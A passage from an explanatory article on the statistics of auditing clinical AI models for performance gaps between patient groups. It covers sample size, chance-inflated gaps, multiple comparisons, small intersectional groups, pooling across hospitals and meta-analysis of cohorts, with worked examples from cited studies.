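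Suppose the true sensitivities are 85% and 80%, 10% of each group is ill, the groups are equally large and t is zero. Then σ₁² is 1.275, σ₂² is 1.6, and n = 7.85 × (2.55 + 3.2)/0.0025, or about 18,000. Each group therefore needs about 9,000 patients, 900 of them ill.

The same reasoning shows what an existing dataset can detect. The figures below are approximate and assume a sensitivity near 80% in both groups:

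| Ill patients per group | Patients per group at 10% prevalence | 95% interval for one group | Smallest gap detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 400 | ±12 points | 25 points |
| 100 | 1,000 | ±8 points | 16 points |
| 250 | 2,500 | ±5 points | 10 points |
| 900 | 9,000 | ±3 points | 5 points |

With 50 ill women and 50 ill men, Hospital A could reliably detect only gaps of about 22 points or more. Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many patients.

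Singh and colleagues show that an audit needs the fewest patients when each group's share of the sample is proportional to its σ. If the disease affected 10% of group 1 but only 2% of group 2, with the same sensitivities as before, group 2 should make up 71% of the sample. The audit would then need about 49,000 patients, compared with 58,000 if the groups were equally large.

These calculations require auditors to guess the model's sensitivity from earlier audits or a small pilot study. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, object to treating such guesses as certain. A study's precision also depends on chance. A group of 400 patients with a prevalence of 10% contains 40 ill patients on average, but the number could easily be 30 or 50. Sadatsafavi and colleagues draw many plausible values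 for the model's performance, simulate a study for each and record how wide the intervals are. Auditors can then choose a sample large enough to give them, say, a 90% chance of the precision they want, including within minority groups.

### Why the gap between best and worst groups is too large

When an audit covers several groups, the measured gap between the best and worst groups is larger on average than the true gap. Suppose four groups each have 100 ill patients, and the model's true sensitivity is 80% in every group. Each group's result has a standard error of 4 points, so some results will be above 80% and others below it by chance. The expected difference between the highest and lowest results is about 2.06 standard errors, or 8 points, although the true gap is zero. With ten groups of the same size, it would be about 12 points.

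Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found this upward bias in every summary of group differences they examined, including the best–worst gap and the variance between groups. They proved it for some measures and used simulations for the rest. The bias grew as they divided 5,000 simulated people into more groups. An auditor who finds a wider best–worst gap across eight age bands than between two sexes therefore can't conclude that the model is less fair by age than by sex.

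Lum and colleagues correct the variance, because its bias has a simple formula:

corrected variance = observed variance between groups − average squared standard error

To correct the variance between groups for chance, subtract the average squared standard error from the observed variance, and use zero if the result is negative. Suppose four groups of 100 ill patients have observed sensitivities of 75%, 79%, 81% and 85%. The gap between the best and worst groups is 10 points, and the observed variance is 17.3 squared points, which is a standard deviation of 4.2 points. Subtracting the average squared standard error of 15.9 leaves a corrected variance of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so chance could account for most of the differences between these groups.

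Analysts usually compute an interval for a complicated measure with the bootstrap, as in the chest X-ray study. They resample patients with replacement, recalculate the measure for each new sample, and use the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Resampling worsens the bias in the best–worst gap and the variance, because the observed sensitivities already differ by chance and it adds more chance differences. In the example with four equally well-served groups, the resampled gaps would average about 12 points, compared with 8 in the original data and a true gap of zero.

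To correct the variance in each bootstrap sample, analysts must subtract both rounds of chance. For a group with n ill patients and a resampled sensitivity of s, Lum and colleagues subtract 2s(1 − s)/n − s(1 − s)/n², nearly twice the ordinary squared standard error, again averaged over the groups. They checked this "double correction" in 1,000 simulated datasets with 100 groups. The table shows how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true variance when all groups were the same size:

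| True performance | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in all groups | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Different between groups | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |

For a model that predicts income from American census data, the uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in sensitivity between racial groups and between age groups. With the double correction, the intervals included zero.

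The method depends on a good estimate of each group's standard error, which is hardest to get in the smallest groups. It corrects the variance but not the gap between the best and worst groups. Auditors who want to report that gap can compare it with the gaps that chance alone would produce, as Lotfinia and colleagues did for chest X-rays.

### Several images of one patient

The sample size in all of these formulas is the number of independent patients. If a model misses glaucoma in one photograph of an eye, it will probably miss it in another photograph of the same eye, so the second adds little information. A dataset can have many more images than patients. Lin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving model fairness in image-based computer-aided diagnosis*, used 37,399 eye images from 1,636 people, about 23 per person, to detect glaucoma. Another of their datasets had 66,060 images from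 4,566 people.

A standard approximation gives the number of independent images that would carry as much information:

effective number = images / [1 + (m − 1)r]

Here m is the number of images per patient and r is the correlation between the model's results on two images of the same patient. The glaucoma data include 773 positive images of Black participants. If each of these participants had 10 positive images and r were 0.5, the 773 images would give as much information as about 141 independent ones. The interval around a sensitivity of 80% would then be ±6.6 points, compared with ±2.8 if every image were independent. These values of m and r are invented, but auditors can estimate both from their data.

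The simplest remedy is to use one image per patient. Auditors who want to keep all the images can resample whole patients, as Lotfinia and colleagues did to avoid false alarms. The same caution applies to repeat visits in the AD-CARE data.

### Many comparisons

An audit with three cohorts, three sensitive attributes and four performance measures involves at least 36 comparisons. If no true gaps existed and the comparisons were independent, the chance of finding at least one "significant" gap at the 5% level would be 84%.

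The strictest common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. It keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%, but makes real gaps harder to detect. With 36 comparisons, detecting a gap between 85% and 80% sensitivity would take about 1,900 ill patients per group instead of 900.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups to a chosen level. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) sets out the steps for a fairness audit. Auditors calculate a p-value for each group, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if no true gap exists. They sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the first with 1/m of the chosen level, the second with 2/m and so on, where m is the number of groups.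 They find the last p-value that is no larger than its limit, then flag that group and all those before it. With five groups, a level of 5% and p-values of 0.004, 0.018, 0.028, 0.20 and 0.60, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The procedure flags three groups, while Bonferroni, with a limit of 0.01 for every group, flags only one.

Which error rate to control depends on what the auditors want to claim. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, argue that wrongly flagging a group does less damage than wrongly certifying that the model works well for it. They audited COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, in 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. To flag groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 points above average, they allowed up to 10% of the flags to be false on average. To certify good performance, they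 require confidence bounds that hold for all groups at once. They calculate these bounds by resampling the data many times, recording the largest error across all groups each time, and widening every group's bound to allow for it. Errors in very small groups vary so much that they would make every group's bounds too wide to be useful, so the method rescales the errors by group size.

The groups in an audit can overlap. Black women, for example, appear in the results for women, for Black patients and for Black women. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) prove in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* that their version of Benjamini–Hochberg controls false flags in large samples, but only for groups that don't overlap.

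### Groups defined by several attributes

Combining attributes can produce very small groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 5,000 patients with diabetes. Of these, 2,689 were female, 620 were female and over 80, and only 6 were female, over 80 and Hispanic. Combining two genders, four age bands and four racial or ethnic categories made 32 groups, of which 8 had fewer than 10 patients and nearly half had fewer than 25. Sensitivity is calculated from even fewer patients, because it uses only those in each group who have the condition being diagnosed.

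Many auditors drop groups with few positive cases, which avoids publishing unreliable figures but hides any failures of the model in those groups. Lin and colleagues did so in their data on macular degeneration, an eye disease, where only 25 of 2,252 images of Black participants were positive for the late stage. Auditors can instead report the count and the interval. A result of 3 out of 6, with a Wilson interval from 19% to 81%, is nearly uninformative, but readers can see that the group exists and that nobody knows how well the model works for it.

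Merging small groups gives a more precise result but can hide poor performance in one of them, as a wide age band can. If a model finds 12 of 20 ill patients in one group (60%) and 54 of 60 in another (90%), the merged figure is 82.5%. That is almost the same as a third group's 82%, although the model still misses 40% of the ill patients in the first group. Merging is easier to defend when there is a medical reason to expect similar performance and the auditors choose the groups before they see the results.

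Structured regression keeps every group but uses information from related ones. To estimate performance for Hispanic women over 80, it draws on results for other Hispanic patients, other women and other people over 80. Herlihy and colleagues write each group's estimate as a sum:

estimate = overall level + effects of age, race and gender + an effect for this exact group

The regression can also include averages of clinical characteristics, such as earlier hospital visits. It estimates effects that fit the observed results, giving less weight to noisy groups and adding a penalty for every effect that differs from zero. Without a penalty, each group's estimate equals its raw result, while a very large penalty gives all groups the same estimate. Herlihy and colleagues choose the size of the penalty by testing which value gives the best predictions on data that the regression has not used.

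The researchers tested structured regression on a model that predicts whether patients with diabetes will return to hospital within 30 days. They treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the whole population, so that they knew the true result for each group, and drew 20 samples of 5,000. Structured regression came much closer to the truth than the raw results, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals contained the truth about as often as they should and were up to 20% narrower. Narrowing an interval by 20% would normally take about 56% more patients. That is a useful gain, but a group of six patients would still be too small for a reliable estimate.

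The drawback is that the estimates lean towards what is typical. For example, empirical Bayes, a simpler method that performed about as well in the same tests, moves each group's result towards the overall average, and moves small groups further. Suppose the average sensitivity is 80%, true sensitivities vary between groups with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the model finds half of the ill patients in one group. If that group has 100 ill patients, the estimate is about 62%. If it has 10, the estimate is 76%. That is a sensible guess when most groups are similar, but if the model really misses half of the ill patients in the small group, the estimate largely hides the problem. Structured regression can make the same mistake when a model fails at one combination of attributes but works well for each attribute separately. Its intervals have good coverage on average over all groups, but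 this doesn't guarantee good coverage for an unusual group. Auditors should therefore print the raw counts beside the adjusted estimates.

Small intersectional groups also exaggerate the gap between the groups for which a model performs best and worst. Lin and colleagues measured how reliably a model ranked each group's ill patients above healthy ones, and found that this gap was larger for combinations of attributes than for single attributes. They concluded that combining attributes amplifies the model's bias. That may be true, but having more and smaller groups would widen the measured gap by chance even if the model worked equally well for everyone.

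### Searching for groups nobody named in advance

A model may fail for groups of patients that no list of demographic groups would include. Two methods published in 2026 search for these groups. Because a search makes very many comparisons, the worst group it finds will look bad partly by chance, so both methods need protection against false discoveries.

In *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, Neher and Wolfson (2026) build an "unfairness tree" that repeatedly splits patients in two. At each branch, the method orders patients by one characteristic, such as age, and keeps running totals of their predicted risks and actual outcomes from youngest to oldest, each as a share of its final sum. If the model is well calibrated at every age, the two totals rise together. The test statistic is the largest distance between them. To estimate the distance expected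 by chance, the method shuffles the pairs of predictions and outcomes among the patients 500 times. It does the same for every characteristic, applies a Bonferroni correction, and splits the patients only if the strongest result is still significant.

In simulations of 1,000 patients with no real differences, the tree made a false split 4.8% of the time, close to the intended 5%. When the simulated miscalibration was large, it split 94% of the time. Neher and Wolfson then used data from 30,510 patients in a heart attack trial, building the trees on one part of the data and checking them on another. For one model that predicts death within 30 days, the tree found a group of 5,013 patients whose risk the model underestimated. These patients were outside the United States, were treated more slowly and had no earlier cardiovascular disease. The differences between groups were largely similar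 in the second part of the data, especially after the team removed groups of fewer than 50 patients.

The correction controls false alarms at each branch but not over the whole tree. Neher and Wolfson describe the sizes of the gaps the tree finds as exploratory. They ran the simulations only for calibration, so the rate of false splits for sensitivity is unknown.

In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) look for subgroups in images instead of patient characteristics. Their model detects an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. A second, general-purpose image model converts each X-ray into a list of numbers, and a clustering program uses those numbers and the first model's predictions to sort the X-rays into 15 groups. They formed the groups on 22,263 images and measured performance on 22,281 others, so chance errors in the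 first set could not inflate the gaps in the second. They also applied a Bonferroni correction. Sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98% across the 15 groups, compared with 39% to 60% across groups based on recorded information such as sex, race and the angle of the X-ray.

Part of that contrast follows from how the method forms groups. Because it uses the model's predictions, it can put images with high scores together. The model will call nearly all of them positive, so sensitivity will be high and specificity low. The group with 98% sensitivity had 2% specificity, and the team's analysis identified high scores as the group's defining feature. The team's tests also treat images as independent, although the data come from CheXpert, which often has several X-rays of one patient. The groups with a recognisable clinical feature are more useful. One contained many patients with pacemakers, and when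 the team retrained the model to do better on that group, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on images with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so that improvement is uncertain.

### "No significant gap" and "a small gap"

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data are inconsistent with a gap of exactly zero. A small audit will often find no significant gap because its intervals are wide. When Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable differences in missed cases between their diabetes groups, they concluded that the samples were too small and explicitly did not conclude that the model performed equally well. A very large audit, however, can find a significant gap that is too small to matter.

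To show that a gap is small, auditors need an equivalence test. They choose a margin in advance, the largest gap they would consider unimportant, and start by assuming the true gap is at least that large. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes the usual version, called two one-sided tests. At the 5% level, the gap passes if its entire 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests, one for each direction, has a 5% error rate.

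With a margin of 5 points, the invented cohorts and a much larger invented audit give these results:

| Data | Gap in sensitivity | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 20 points | 7 to 33 | Larger than the margin |
| Hospital B | 10 points | −5 to 25 | Undecided |
| Volunteer study | 0 points | −13 to 13 | Undecided |
| 20,000 ill patients per group | 1.5 points | 0.9 to 2.1 | Smaller than the margin, but not zero |

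The volunteer study's gap of zero is therefore not evidence that the true gap is small. If the model's true sensitivity were 80% in both groups, auditors would need about 1,100 ill patients per group to have an 80% chance of passing this test. If the true gap were 2 percentage points, they would need about 2,200. An audit can claim small gaps for every group only if it passes the test for every group, so the outcome usually depends on the smallest group.

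Auditors must set the margin before they see the results, because otherwise they could choose one that the model passes. The choice is a judgment that should reflect how much harm the extra missed cases would do, and Singh and colleagues suggest looking at the gap that existed before anyone used the model. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026), an evaluation of a detector for speech recordings, used a margin of 2 points and a stricter 99% interval to compare male and female speakers. Even random halves of one dataset, with 1,280 recordings each, could produce intervals too wide to pass, and few medical audits have that many ill patients in each group.

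The choice of test also decides who bears the burden of proof. With an equivalence test, a developer must show that the gap is small, and a lack of data counts against the model. Tang and colleagues instead assume that the gap is within the tolerated range unless the data show otherwise. They offer a strict test for formally declaring a violation and a more sensitive one for early warnings. The more sensitive test raises more false alarms when the true gap is close to the limit. Based on the simple interval above, Hospital A's data would support formally declaring a violation of a 5-point limit, provided that the auditors had named women as the group at risk before seeing the results.

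### A cancer audit as a test case

In *Towards machine learning fairness in classifying multicategory causes of deaths*, Feng, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared five kinds of model by age, sex and race in patients with colorectal or lung cancer. The models used gene activity to sort patients into four categories, based on whether they had died and whether their disease had progressed. These were not diagnostic models, but auditing them raises the same questions about group size.

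The paper's abstract gives 515 colorectal and 589 lung patients, but its results section swaps the two numbers. The group counts support the results section. The lung patients add up to 515 whether grouped by sex, age, race or outcome. The colorectal patients add up to 589 by sex or by race, but to 591 by age or by outcome, and the paper doesn't explain the two extra patients.

The racial groups were much smaller. The colorectal data had 283 White patients, 64 Black patients, 12 Asian or Pacific Islander patients, 1 American Indian or Alaska Native patient and 229 patients whose race was unknown. The lung data had 52 Black patients. Even if the team had tested a model on all 64 Black colorectal patients, an accuracy of 75% would have had an interval of about ±11 points, and a comparison with White patients could have reliably detected only gaps of about 17 points or more. Estimates for each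 outcome are even less precise. Only 35 colorectal patients had died without known progression, and if the rate was the same among Black patients, about four of them had. One more error among those four would lower the model's sensitivity for that outcome in Black patients by 25 points.

The team ran each model 20 times and reported the mean and standard deviation. Repeated runs show how much the results depend on how patients were randomly split into training and test sets, but they add no new patients. Treating the 20 runs as independent samples would make the results look far more certain than they are.

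The comparisons by sex include more people. One model correctly classified 77% of women and 62% of men with colorectal cancer. If those figures covered all 279 women and 310 men, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about 8 to 22 points. If they covered only a test set of a fifth of the patients, the interval would run from about −1 to 31 points. This gap was among the largest found across five models and two cancers, so it probably overstates the true one.

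Feng and colleagues conclude that the models "exhibit significant biases" and that merging groups could help reduce them. One model's accuracy for colorectal patients aged 73 or over differed from its accuracy for the two younger groups by 10.9% and 8.6%. When the team merged the oldest patients with either younger group, the differences fell to 0.8% and 0.4%. Merging did not change the model, so it still made the same errors on the oldest patients.

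## What several cohorts add to one

Auditors can use several cohorts to include more patients, to test whether a gap recurs, or to see how much it varies between settings. In the invented audit, the gap in sensitivity between women and men was 20 percentage points in the first cohort, 10 in the second and 0 in the third.

Adding up patients helps only if the auditors are willing to assume the true gap is the same in all three cohorts. They can then average the three results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Here the average is 10 points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 19, narrower than Hospital A's interval of 5 to 35. To test whether the gap recurs, they must analyze the cohorts separately and check whether each one shows a gap in the same direction. Measuring how much the gap varies between settings takes many cohorts, because a hospital counts as one setting however many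 patients it has.

A model's performance can vary a great deal between settings. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation* describes tests, in many cohorts, of a model that predicts how well patients will recover from bleeding from a burst brain aneurysm. Its c-statistic (the same as the AUROC for a yes-or-no outcome) averaged 0.74 but ranged from 0.52 to 0.84. A team with only one of these cohorts could have concluded that the model was nearly worthless or very good. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* calls a single validation study "only a snapshot". *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* links such variation to differences in case mix, disease frequency and entry rules. If these differences affect one group more than another, the performance gap between the groups will also vary from cohort to cohort.

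### How pooling creates a gap

The simplest way to use several cohorts is to pool their patients, but this can produce a gap in error rates between groups that none of the cohorts contains. Suppose a model has a false positive rate of 10% for everyone in hospital 1 and 30% for everyone in hospital 2. Groups A and B each have 1,000 healthy patients, but 80% of group A's come from hospital 1 and 80% of group B's from hospital 2. The pooled false positive rate is then 14% for group A and 26% for group B.

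| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms in group A | 80 of 800 (10%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 140 of 1,000 (14%) |
| False alarms in group B | 20 of 200 (10%) | 240 of 800 (30%) | 260 of 1,000 (26%) |
| Gap | 0 points | 0 points | 12 points |

Pooling can also reverse a real gap. If the false positive rate for group A were 5 points higher in each hospital, at 15% and 35%, its pooled rate would be 19%. Group A would still appear to do 7 points better than group B, despite doing worse in both hospitals. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) illustrates it with admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. Overall, 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants got in, but most of the departments in the example accepted a larger share of women than of men. The overall gap arose because women and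 men had applied to different departments.

The chest X-ray data that Lotfinia and colleagues used have the same problem. All 552 Hispanic or Latino test patients came from Boston, while 1,082 of the 1,407 Asian test patients came from Stanford. In the pooled data, one model for collapsed lungs had a false positive rate of 34% for Asian patients and 11% for Hispanic or Latino patients. Differences between the hospitals could account for much of that gap.

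If hospitals 1 and 2 serve a whole region, the pooled gap is accurate for that region, where healthy people in group B get almost twice as many false alarms as those in group A. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the model treats the two groups differently. Raising the threshold for group B would create a gap inside both hospitals, whereas finding out why hospital 2 has so many false alarms could help both groups.

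### Comparing groups within each cohort

The alternative is to calculate the gap within each cohort and then combine the gaps. Researchers combining clinical trials face the same choice when they want to know whether a treatment works better for some patients than for others. *Meta-analytical methods to identify who benefits most from treatments* (Fisher, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017) calls the within-trial method "deft". It describes combining each subgroup's results across trials before comparing the subgroups as "deluded", because this mixes differences between trials with differences between patients.

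Fisher and colleagues give the example of a programme that sends stroke patients home early with support, and ask whether it shortened hospital stays more for patients who had a carer. The deluded method suggested that patients with a carer benefited slightly less (a difference of 2.2, P = 0.39), while the deft method suggested that they benefited more (a difference of 6.6 in the other direction, P = 0.077). Neither result was statistically significant. Of 82 published meta-analyses they reviewed, only two clearly used the deft method. Nineteen used the deluded one, and 54 didn't give enough detail to tell.

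The within-cohort method can't use a cohort that contains only one group. Fisher and colleagues had to leave out a large trial from Montreal because every patient in it had a carer. In the AD-CARE evaluation, the two Chinese hospitals would drop out of the race comparison for the same reason. The remaining estimate is less precise, but the auditors avoid mistaking a difference between hospitals for a difference between races.

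Auditors can also fit one regression to all patients. Hua, Burke and colleagues (2016), in *One‐stage individual participant data meta‐analysis models*, warn that such a model must separate the information within studies from the information across them. An auditor would therefore give each cohort its own baseline error rate and estimate the group difference only by comparing patients in the same cohort. A regression that includes group but ignores cohort would reproduce the false gap of 12 points.

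### Combining three gaps

Random-effects meta-analysis is the usual way to combine estimates that may differ between settings. It assumes each cohort has its own true gap, and that these gaps follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. Suppose three cohorts have estimated gaps of 10, 2 and −3 points, each with a standard error of 3 points. A negative gap means the other group does worse.

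Because the standard errors are equal, the estimated mean is the simple average, 3 points. The variance of the three gaps is (7² + 1² + 6²)/2 = 43. Chance within each cohort accounts for about 3² = 9 of this, which leaves a between-cohort variance of τ² = 34, or a standard deviation of 5.8 points. The standard error of the mean is √(43/3) = 3.8, so the approximate 95% confidence interval for the average gap is −4 to 10 points.

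That interval is for the average over all such settings. A hospital that is considering the model wants to know what gap to expect among its own patients, and for this it needs a prediction interval:

prediction interval = mean ± t × √(τ² + standard error of the mean²)

*Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* recommends this formula for measures such as AUROC and calibration, and it works the same way for gaps. Here t comes from a t-distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of cohorts. With three cohorts, there is one degree of freedom and t is 12.7. The interval is therefore 3 ± 12.7 × √(34 + 14.3), or −85 to 91 points, which covers almost all of the possible range for a gap in sensitivity, −100 to 100 points.

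More patients in the same three cohorts would not help. If each cohort were 36 times as large and the gaps stayed the same, the standard errors would fall to 0.5 points, but the prediction interval would still extend more than 90 points either side of the mean. More cohorts do help. The table assumes the same mean, τ and standard errors throughout:

| Cohorts | t | 95% prediction interval for a new cohort |
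|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.7 | −85 to 91 points |
| 5 | 3.2 | −18 to 24 points |
| 10 | 2.3 | −11 to 17 points |
| 20 | 2.1 | −10 to 16 points |

Even with hundreds of cohorts, the interval would still extend about 11 points on each side, because the gap itself varies that much between settings.

The formula also depends on the bell curve, which nobody can check with three points. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* calls the use of the t-distribution an "ad hoc" way to allow for the uncertainty in τ. A Bayesian analysis can give a narrower interval by adding outside information about how much gaps usually vary, but *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* cautions that its results can depend heavily on the analysts' assumptions. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (Mátrai, Kói and colleagues, 2026)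 defines the interval as applying to a new study that is similar to the old ones, so an interval from ten university hospitals is of little use for predicting the gap at a rural clinic.

With three cohorts, auditors should report each cohort's gap with its own interval. An average of 3 points would hide that one hospital has a substantial gap and another may have none, or a gap in the opposite direction.

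### Two heart-risk scores in three datasets

Kartoun, Khurshid and colleagues (2022) kept their cohorts separate in *Prediction performance and fairness heterogeneity in cardiovascular risk models*. They tested two established scores. CHARGE-AF predicts atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, within five years. The Pooled Cohort Equations (PCE) predict a heart attack or stroke within ten. Both scores predict future illness, but their performance can be compared between groups in the same way as a diagnostic model's.

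People entered the three datasets in different ways. Explorys combines health records from many American health systems, and the team included people with two outpatient visits at least two years apart. For Mass General Brigham, a hospital network in New England, the team required two primary care visits one to three years apart. UK Biobank participants are volunteers. After the team removed people with missing data, the atrial fibrillation analysis covered 4,750,660 people in Explorys, 174,644 in Mass General Brigham and 445,329 in UK Biobank. The team used a high-risk threshold of 5% for atrial fibrillation and 7.5% for heart attack or stroke.

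Some of the largest gaps in Explorys were as follows:

| Score | Comparison | Difference in sensitivity | Difference in specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHARGE-AF | Women minus men | −31 points (ages 65–74) | +33 points (ages 65–74) |
| CHARGE-AF | Black minus White patients | −17 points (ages 75–84) | +23 points (ages 75–84) |
| PCE | Women minus men | −38 points (ages 50–59) | +44 points (ages 60–69) |
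| PCE | Black minus White patients | +24 points (ages 50–59) | −24 points (ages 50–59) |

In all three datasets, both scores missed a larger share of the women who later fell ill than of the men who did. For CHARGE-AF, the sex and race gaps were similar in Explorys and Mass General Brigham but smaller in UK Biobank. Ranking also got worse with age in every dataset. In Explorys, the chance that CHARGE-AF gave a higher score to the person who developed atrial fibrillation sooner fell from 72% at ages 45 to 54 to 57% at ages 85 to 90.

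The study is good evidence that the sex gap is not peculiar to one health system, but weaker evidence of how large the gap would be elsewhere. Explorys includes millions of people, so the 95% interval for its 31-point gap is narrow (30.4 to 31.9), but that interval accounts only for chance within Explorys, not for variation between datasets. Explorys also pools data from several health systems, so part of its gaps could come from differences between those systems. UK Biobank has no results for ages 75 to 84, where the CHARGE-AF race gap was most noticeable, so only two datasets can be used to check whether that gap recurs.

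The race gaps ran in opposite directions for the two scores. CHARGE-AF adds risk for White race, and it had lower sensitivity and higher specificity in Black patients. The PCE gave Black patients higher risks, and it had higher sensitivity and lower specificity in that group. The scores predict different diseases, which limits the comparison, but the reversal makes a single explanation based on the patients alone less plausible.

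### Does a fair model stay fair elsewhere?

In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a model to recognise common skin conditions from photographs and patient information. The cases came from an online dermatology service that covered 17 sites in two American states. The team counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three suggestions. The accuracy gap between the best and worst age groups was 1.05 points on 1,924 new cases from the same service and 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

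According to Schrouff and colleagues, a gap in sensitivity or false positive rate stays the same at a new hospital if patients of the same group and true diagnosis have the same distribution of inputs as at the old one. For a gap between women and men, the inputs from ill women must be distributed the same way at both hospitals, and likewise for healthy women, ill men and healthy men. The mix of groups and the prevalence of the disease can differ without affecting these two gaps. A change in severity or in the type of camera breaks the condition.

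The Colombian cohort differed in several ways at once, so fixing any one of them would have left the others in place. Patients were older, with a median age of 44 instead of 40. Three skin conditions had significantly different frequencies even after the team adjusted for age and sex. The images also differed. For example, among older women with one kind of growth, the median case had five photographs in Colombia and three in the United States.

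The team's second experiment took place within one Boston hospital. They trained a model to predict stays of more than three days in general intensive care units, then tested it in the hospital's cardiac units. The gap between age groups was about 7 points in both settings, but patients aged 45 to 64 were among the groups the model served worse in the general units and better in the cardiac units. An audit that reported only the size of the gap would have missed this reversal.

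In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked whether models with smaller gaps in one dataset also have smaller gaps in others. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, one for each combination of four labels (fluid around the lungs, collapsed lung, enlarged heart and no finding), four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex with race), six training methods (several meant to reduce gaps), 12 settings and three random starts. They focused on missed disease, so for the "no finding" label they counted ill patients whom the model called healthy.

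When tested on other Boston patients, models trained in the ordinary way had a 20-point gap in the rate of missed cases of enlarged heart between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. Some of the corrective methods closed this gap with almost no loss of AUROC.

Yang and colleagues then tested the models on a merged set of images from five other collections. Models with a higher AUROC in Boston tended to have a higher one elsewhere, but their fairness gaps were much less predictable. For each of the 16 combinations of label and attribute, the team calculated the correlation between a model's gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs by age, but −0.50 for collapsed lungs by sex and race. It was negative in five combinations and between 0 and 0.5 in another three. Where it was negative, the fairest models in Boston tended to be less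 fair at other hospitals.

Comparing cohorts can also show how a gap appears. At Stanford, where it was trained, a model for recognising X-rays with no finding was about equally likely to call ill women and ill men healthy, with a gap of −0.1 points. In Boston, this error rate rose for both, by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, and the gap became 3.2 points.

The merged test set weakens the study's evidence on transfer because it brings back the problem of pooling. Fluid around the lungs appears in 38.6% of Stanford's images and 5.9% of those from a Spanish hospital, and the collections also have different mixes of ages. Some of the change in the age and sex gaps could therefore come from combining the collections. Race is less affected, since only Stanford's collection, of the five, had race data. Yang and colleagues also chose decision thresholds separately for each dataset,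 whereas a hospital might keep the developer's threshold. The study still gives good reason not to treat a small gap in one dataset as evidence of a small gap in another.

### What newer studies change

Yang and colleagues also looked for a better way to choose a model before data from the new hospital are available. They measured how well each model's internal features predicted patients' age, race or sex, and chose the model whose features predicted them worst. Across 42 combinations of external dataset, label and attribute, this gave smaller fairness gaps on average than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. The reported p-value, below 10⁻⁹³, overstates the certainty because it appears to come from comparing 1,000 bootstrap results for each method. Running more bootstraps would lower the p-value further without adding any patients.

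More recent results make that advice look less general. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, compared several ways of building a classifier on one existing chest X-ray encoder. The encoder's early layers contained the least information about race but led to the largest gaps between groups. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) argues that removing demographic information can create new bias. In its experiment on Stanford X-rays, the researchers deleted half of the women's positive images from both the training and the test data, so the experiment doesn't measure performance at a new hospital and can't overturn Yang's results on external data. Together, the two studies suggest that auditors should measure gaps between groups directly rather than infer fairness from a lack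 of demographic information.

*Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025) gives a more hopeful result for models that outline the heart on magnetic resonance images. Training the model on more examples from the under-represented ethnic group reduced the performance gap between groups on the original data but not on external data. Earlier work had found that the main differences between ethnic groups in these images lay outside the heart. When the researchers cropped the images around the heart, performance on the external data improved for both groups. The study covers only one task and one external dataset, but it suggests that a remedy aimed at a known cause may transfer better than a generic one.

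Training on several sources does not guarantee a fair model. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) describes models that predict death in hospital, and treats urgent, elective and emergency admissions as separate data sources. Adding a source to the training data improved performance for some racial groups and worsened it for others, with no consistent pattern. In one case, performance for Hispanic patients fell by more than it rose for any other group.

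These results favour an audit at each hospital that plans to use a model. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) makes the same recommendation after studying a different problem, in which equally accurate models can give the same patient conflicting predictions. Its measure of how vulnerable patient groups are to such conflicts ranged from 0.032 to 0.394 across 145 American hospitals. Some of that range must be due to chance, since a hospital needed only 50 test patients to be included.

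### If a gap recurs, is the model the cause?

When the same gap appears in every cohort, the cause could be the model or any of the many other things the cohorts may have in common.

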